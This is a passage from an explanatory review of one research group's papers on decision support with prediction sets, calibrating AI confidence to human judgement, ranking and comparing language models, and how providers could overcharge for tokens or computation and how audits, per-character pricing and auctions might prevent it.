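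The group caps how often a decision support system causes counterfactual harm, which *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines as a person erring with the system's help when they would have been right without it. Under the assumption of counterfactual monotonicity, this happens exactly when the person would have been right alone and the system's list of suggested answers lacks the right one. The researchers can therefore use answers that people gave on their own to estimate the harm before anyone uses the system.

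They count the harmful cases among n such answers, add one for safety, and divide by n + 1. They allow only settings that keep the result at or below the cap. With 199 answers and a cap of 5 per cent, a setting may produce at most nine harmful cases, because (9 + 1)/200 is 0.05.

The researchers tried this on existing answers to the noisy photographs, with lists from five classifiers. For most of these tests they had to simulate how people would choose from the lists, but they also used the real choices from the image study. Every setting that removed options caused some harm. Limiting harm also limited accuracy, because a cap of 1 per cent ruled out the most accurate settings.

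These caps depend on the untestable assumption. Straitouri and colleagues also offer a version that needs only the testable condition, but it gives a range for the harm, which they acknowledge is often wide. The upper end of the range includes every case in which the person alone would be wrong and the list contains the right answer. In the image study, people alone were wrong 24 per cent of the time and the classifier about 15 per cent. The upper end is therefore at least 9 per cent even with one-item lists, and longer lists can only add to these cases. So the testable condition alone can't guarantee a cap of 5 per cent on these images.

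The cap also counts all mistakes equally and holds only on average, so the harm could fall mostly on one group of patients. It limits errors but doesn't give anyone the right to overrule the list.

### Making the AI's confidence easier to use

Many systems still show one prediction with a confidence figure and leave the person free to ignore it. The usual advice is to calibrate the figure, so that events the AI gives a 60 per cent chance happen 60 per cent of the time. The group argues that this isn't enough, because people also have their own impression of the case.

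Suppose the AI gives each patient in two equally large groups a 60 per cent chance of being ill, and the doctor suspects illness more strongly in the first group. If 50 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second are ill, the AI is calibrated, but the doctor will be more inclined to treat the group in which fewer patients are ill. The researchers use the term human-alignment for a condition that rules this out. The outcome must never become less likely when the person's confidence, the AI's confidence or both go up, though the two confidence levels don't have to match.

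In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the effect of alignment in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from it. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated, and the researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the least aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more red cards than the AI's confidence suggested, and too many when it had fewer.

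When a player's first guess was not the better bet for that pile, players in the two well-aligned groups switched to the better bet at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. But the groups also differed in the cards they saw. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its cards were chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's. For this group, the researchers adjusted the AI's figures using data from 302 other players, which cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. The improvement over the least aligned group was only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for it was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. This smaller effect is more relevant to designers, who can adjust an AI's figures but usually can't choose what evidence people see.

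Alignment may also help people learn when to trust an AI. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) considered someone who makes the same kind of yes-or-no decision many times and always finds out the right answer. If the person has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten, there are 40 combinations, and in general the person has to learn what to do in each. Under perfect alignment, they only need to learn four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence, and say yes whenever the AI's confidence is above the threshold. In general, the total loss from having to learn over T decisions grows at least as fast as √(40·T). With alignment, it grows no faster than √(4·T·log T), up to a constant, regardless of how many confidence levels the AI has.

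The researchers replayed the card game and four other tasks from an existing dataset. Although alignment was imperfect, algorithms that used thresholds learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except when guessing from census data whether somebody earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. In that task, a higher figure from the AI did not reliably make a yes more likely. The learners were algorithms, so whether people also learn faster is still an open question.

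The analysis also assumes that the degree of alignment stays fixed. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) suggests that it may not, because people's self-confidence may drift towards the AI's confidence. If it does, figures adjusted to people's initial self-confidence may no longer suit them.

### How this compares with other teams' evidence

Complementarity is uncommon in the wider literature. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone was better than people alone. The wildfire game is a decision task in which the AI is better than people, so even a small gain over the AI is notable.

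It's less clear that forced choice caused the improvement. Neither the image study nor the wildfire game had a group that saw the AI's single best answer with its confidence, which is the ordinary advice that forced choice is meant to improve on. That comparison matters because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, a prediction set doesn't show which of its members is most likely, whereas calibrated probabilities do. They also describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which some people used the set to narrow their options, as Gomez-Rodriguez's group intends. Others chose an answer first and then checked whether it was in the set, which they could do without being restricted to the set.

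Rare categories are another difficulty, because a list can contain the right answer often enough on average and still regularly omit it when it is a rare category. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) examined this with plant and animal photographs and simulated decision makers. A different way of scoring categories raised accuracy for the worst-served species and lowered it only slightly for the best-served ones. The group's image study used only 16 everyday categories, so it provides little evidence about this problem.

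The group's own participants were laypeople. The researchers cite cost as an obstacle to large studies with experts, and the image study cost £7,150 even with lay participants. Straitouri and colleagues point to a Google tool that suggests a set of possible skin conditions for evidence from clinicians. Physicians and nurses who used the tool in a study by Jain and colleagues improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

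## Tests of language models: ranking, randomness and pricing

In the image study, the researchers could measure how good the classifier was because every photograph had a right answer. Many requests to a language model, such as for a letter or advice, have no single right answer, so developers often rank these models by how frequently people prefer their answers to those of other models. Because human comparisons are slow and expensive, many developers use a strong language model as the judge instead.

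### Correcting a judge with a few human verdicts

A judge model's judgements may not match people's preferences. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) addressed this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a few human judgements to correct many machine ones.

Suppose the judge picks model A over model B in 60 per cent of a large sample of comparisons. On a small sample that people have also judged, the judge picks A in 62 per cent of comparisons and people pick A in 55 per cent. The judge overrates A by 7 points on the small sample, so the corrected figure for the large sample is 60 − 7 = 53 per cent.

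The human figure of 55 per cent is unbiased too, but it comes from a small sample. The judge's two figures suggest that this sample, by chance, favoured A by about two points more than the large one did, so the correction subtracts those two points. That helps only if the judge and people tend to agree on individual comparisons, so the method gives the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1. The estimate in the example is then 55 − 2λ, which equals the human figure when λ is 0.

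The researchers use this method to estimate how often people prefer each model to a randomly chosen rival. They then compute a margin of error for all the models together and look for pairs with a clear winner. These pairs determine each model's rank-set, the range of positions that the data allow. If two of twelve models are clearly better than a given model and seven are clearly worse, its rank-set is 3 to 5. At the 95 per cent setting, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every rank-set contains its model's true position, though strictly this guarantee holds only as the number of human comparisons grows without limit.

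The test covered 12 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask their own questions and compare two models' answers. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers drew 6,336 comparisons and used the human verdicts on all of them as a baseline. When GPT-4 alone judged the comparisons, the most likely positions of 7 models, including the top two, differed from the baseline. When the researchers used 990 human verdicts to correct GPT-4, only 3 models' positions differed. The uncorrected ranking also had narrower rank-sets (the sets of positions each model might hold), so it looked more certain even though it was further from people's preferences.

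The baseline included the same 990 verdicts, which slightly favours the corrected ranking. But with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the corrected method also balanced narrow rank-sets and agreement with the baseline better than the 990 verdicts alone did. The researchers report no such gain with the weaker GPT-3.5.

Those models and their rankings are now out of date, but researchers still use models as judges. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as their only judge, which they called a common protocol, and acknowledged that its verdicts may not match people's. Where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and science, researchers usually measure accuracy. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) did so in *Test-Time Compute Games*. They also cite recent proposals to count the cost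 of computation as well as accuracy, because a model can often become more accurate by generating more text.

### Giving two models the same luck

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two identical copies of a model can therefore answer the same question differently, and it may take many runs to show that neither is better.

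Corvelo Benz and colleagues reduce this noise by giving both models the same random numbers. The software adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total, so two models with identical probabilities always give the same answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, whose logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92. If the random numbers are 0.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no", the totals are −0.31 and −0.12, and the model answers "no". With the same random numbers, a model with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has totals of −0.16 and −0.40 and answers "yes".

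Sharing the draws leaves the average difference in accuracy unchanged but makes it easier to measure. Suppose one model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. With separate draws, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. With shared draws, the better model is right whenever the other is, so the difference is 1 in a tenth of the runs and 0 in the rest, and the variance is 0.09. Because the number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, sharing the draws reduces that number by about 80 per cent.

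The savings in the experiments were a little smaller. Comparing two Llama models of different sizes took 40 per cent fewer samples on college computer science questions, and comparing more similar models took up to 75 per cent fewer. The method saved almost no samples when the models were very different. It requires both models to use the same set of tokens, so it mainly suits developers who are comparing versions of their own model. The researchers point out that evaluators often avoid the problem on multiple-choice tests by always taking the most likely token.

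Shared draws can also change a ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues constructed an example with three models and two questions, each with a better and a worse answer:

| Model | Chance of better answer, question 1 | Chance of better answer, question 2 | Win-rate, separate draws | Win-rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
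| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Model 1 comes last with separate draws and first with shared ones. The researchers conclude that a model's apparent lead in existing rankings may be partly due to chance. But the reversal in this example occurs because the win-rate gives no credit for ties, and shared draws produce many more of them. If a tie counted as half a win, both methods would rank model 1 first, model 3 second and model 2 last, which is also the order of their average success rates.

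The effect in the experiment was modest. Six Llama models answered 500 questions, ten times each. With separate draws, the model with 8 billion parameters tied for first with a compressed version of itself. With shared draws, it ranked first alone, and the other four models kept their places. Ties probably contributed here too, since the compressed version's ties with three similar models rose by 11 to 24 per cent.

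### What a model would have written

The sampling method comes from the group's earlier work on counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) start from a story about a captain called Lyra and ask how it would have gone if the model had called her Maeve. Running the model again with the new name would also change the random draws. Their method keeps the draws and changes only the name, so it can isolate the name's effect on the story. They used it to look for bias in a model.

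Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, disputes that this is what "would have" means for a random process. On his account, a counterfactual output comes from a new run on the changed prompt, because the first run gives no information about what would have been drawn for another prompt. Suppose a model outputs yes half the time on each of two prompts. One sampling mechanism might always give both prompts the same answer, and another might always give them opposite answers. Both fit the model's probabilities, so the probabilities alone can't determine what the model would have output on the other prompt.

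Beckers argues that the group's method adds a preference for outputs close to the original. He accepts that this helps when comparing models, but argues that it hinders explaining an output, because a good explanation often identifies a small change in the prompt that would have greatly changed the answer. Running the model afresh also works with commercial models whose sampling software is secret.

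Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that tokens can be the wrong thing to hold constant when asking what a model would have done in a different situation. In their example, a model playing an adventure game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the same scene with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. A token-level method makes "2" more likely in the lion scene, although the first choice was cautious. Their method infers that caution and makes the cautious options more likely. In tests on games, short biographies and Reddit comments, it kept meanings more consistent than a token-level method did. However, a person or another model has to choose which features of an action matter.

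Corvelo Benz and colleagues partly concede this, writing that counterfactual stability, the property behind the closeness, "may not always be appropriate" and needs a justification from the subject at hand. The dispute hardly affects the reduction in samples, because sharing the draws doesn't change how often each model is right. It matters much more for the claim that Maeve's story is the one the model would have written.

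### Paying by the token

Most businesses that use large language models pay a provider to run them, usually at a fixed price per token. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that the same text can be split into more or fewer tokens. "Damascus", for instance, might be two tokens or four. A provider that reports four when the model used two doubles the charge for that word, and the user can't check because they see only the text and the reported tokens.

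Competition can strengthen this incentive. A provider that sets its price per token 20 per cent below a rival's and reports 25 per cent more tokens earns the same per answer while looking cheaper.

To estimate the possible gain, the researchers considered a provider that must disclose the model's probabilities and can therefore report only splits that the model might plausibly have produced. They proved that finding the longest such split is NP-hard, but a shortcut was enough to make overcharging profitable. With a small Llama model, the overcharge reached 11.2 per cent when the model drew from the most likely tokens making up 99 per cent of the probability. It fell to 1.8 per cent when that threshold was 95 per cent, and to 0.28 per cent when it was 90 per cent. The tests used a high randomness setting, which suits creative writing and makes unusual splits more plausible. A provider that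 discloses nothing doesn't have to keep its splits plausible, so it could overcharge by more than these figures.

The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. When a bill adds up the prices of individual tokens, the provider could gain by reporting a different split of the same text, unless each token costs as much as its characters would separately. If all characters also have the same price, the bill is that price times the number of characters.

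A provider can convert its price per token to a price per character by multiplying it by the average number of tokens per character. At 0.25 tokens per character, a price of 4 dollars per million tokens becomes 1 dollar per million characters. The average profit margin stays the same, but some answers lose money. For the small Llama model, 92 to 94 per cent of answers remained profitable, depending on the original margin. Unprofitable answers tended to be in languages other than English, where tokens cover fewer characters. Providers might respond by charging more for those languages.

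The researchers acknowledge that charging per character doesn't stop a provider from making answers wordier. It also protects users only where they can see the text. Providers charge for hidden reasoning too, and users can count neither its characters nor its tokens.

Bills can vary even when the provider is honest. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, found that models often answer the same prompt with the same text but split it into tokens differently, particularly in languages other than English. Two users can therefore pay different prices for identical answers. The researchers propose restricting a model to the standard split used in its training, which had little effect on quality or speed in their tests. Anyone with the correct splitting software could then recount the tokens, but a dishonest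 provider could publish software other than the version it uses.

### An audit with an error guarantee

An alternative is to keep charging per token and check the bills. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez designed a test for an auditor who has access to the model. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write the same text, and subtracts this from the number the provider reports.

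The auditor keeps a score M, which starts at 1. After each answer it becomes

M × (1 + λE),

where E is the excess number of tokens and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. This λ is unrelated to the judge's weight in the ranking method. An honest provider's excess averages zero, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. Somebody who starts with 1 euro and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. The auditor therefore flags a provider when M passes 20, which keeps the chance of ever flagging an honest one at or below 5 per cent, however long the audit runs.

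If a provider reports two extra tokens per answer and λ is 0.07, the value used in the Llama tests, the score grows by about 14 per cent per answer and passes 20 after 23 answers, though random variation can delay this. In the experiments, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers and flagged no honest ones in 150 runs for each of three models.

All these providers were simulated, and a real audit would need access that companies may refuse. The researchers point to a provision of the EU's AI Act that lets authorities examine high-risk systems. But in the pricing paper, Artola Velasco and colleagues say such laws mainly address safety and fundamental rights, not billing, so this provision probably would not open many models to a billing audit.

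### Whether providers actually overcharge

The group's papers show that providers have an incentive to misreport tokens and a way to do it. They don't identify any provider that has done so. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that contracts and reputation are weak protection when the gains are large, and cite falsified car emissions data and market manipulation in finance. These cases make the risk credible, but they are little evidence of how common misreporting is among providers of language models.

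The closest evidence from real services concerns a different practice, in which providers secretly make a model write more. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 15 services and flagged 7 for behaviour consistent with this. In tests on models they controlled, their audit caught 85.1 per cent of cases on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent. They count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them, so a flag does not prove that a provider intended to overcharge.

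Their audit also assumes that providers count tokens correctly, so it can't confirm the misreporting that the group describes. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found billing deviations of up to 62.8 per cent at commercial gateways, which are companies that pass requests on to other providers. Some bills are evidently wrong, but the figure doesn't show whether a false split of the text was the cause. Charging by the character wouldn't stop hidden lengthening, because longer answers have more characters.

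### Markets for computation

A provider can also earn more, without misreporting anything, by having a model do more work than the task is worth. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of a provider that can answer with 70 per cent accuracy at a cost to itself of 0.25 dollars, or with 90 per cent accuracy at 1 dollar. The provider charges 25 per cent more than its costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 0.02 dollars.

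The cheap mode is worth $1.40 to the user and costs $0.25 to run, so the user and provider together gain $1.15. The expensive mode is worth $1.80 and costs $1.00, so together they gain $0.80. But the provider makes a profit of $0.25 in the expensive mode and about $0.06 in the cheap one. The only competitor offers the user worse value than either mode, so the provider chooses the expensive mode and the user still buys.

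The researchers proved that if users always pick the best value, the leading provider in such a market raises its computation as far as it can while still offering better value than any rival could. They then simulated markets using the measured accuracy of real models on school mathematics problems. With nine ordinary models, the best possible joint gain was 1.19 times what the market achieved, a loss of 16 per cent. With three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the loss was about 0.6 per cent. These figures depend on assumed profit margins and an assumed value for each point of accuracy.

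As a remedy, the researchers propose an auction. Providers bid a quality and a price, and a platform picks the offer with the best value. The user then pays the winner the monetary value of its quality minus the value of the runner-up's offer. Under this rule, providers do best by choosing the mode with the largest joint gain and bidding their true cost. In the simulations, the auction raised users' value by 29 per cent with the ordinary models and 2.8 per cent with the reasoning models.

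Users don't always benefit from the auction. In the two-provider example, the competitor's best offer is 50 per cent accuracy at a cost of 0.50 dollars, which leaves the user with 0.50 after payment. In the auction, the winner would use its cheap mode but charge 0.90 dollars, leaving the user with 0.50, compared with 0.55 in the ordinary market. The joint gain rises from 0.80 to 1.15 dollars, but the provider takes all of the increase because it has so little competition. The auction also needs a reliable measure of quality, which is easier to find for mathematics than for advice.

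Two preprints from September 2026 continue this work. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a technique in which a model works through a problem several times and takes the majority answer. Providers typically charge for each attempt, so they gain by making unnecessary ones. Audits offer much less protection against this than they do for token counts. Even the best possible audit that kept false alarms below 10 per cent left considerable room to overcharge.

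In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026), Gomez-Rodriguez, Rontogiannis and Artola Velasco study how a platform should distribute questions among providers that differ in quality and cost. In a single pass through a set of school mathematics problems, their platform reached 69.2 per cent accuracy, while choosing the provider with the lowest listed price reached 83.7 per cent for little more than half the payment. One pass gives the platform little time to learn which providers are good, but a user with a short job would have done better by choosing the lowest price.

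Gomez Rodriguez writes on his homepage that he sees "tons of opportunities for future work" in the economics of generative AI, and in October 2026 he announced a NeurIPS tutorial on it. The subject fits his 2019 plan to model strategic behaviour as a game, with providers in place of loan applicants, but it is further from the aim of supporting human decisions. *Test-Time Compute Games* represents users with a formula that turns quality and price into market shares, and none of these studies asked people to choose a model or a provider. Rank-sets and verifiable bills could help with that choice, but testing whether people choose better with them would require an experiment with real users.
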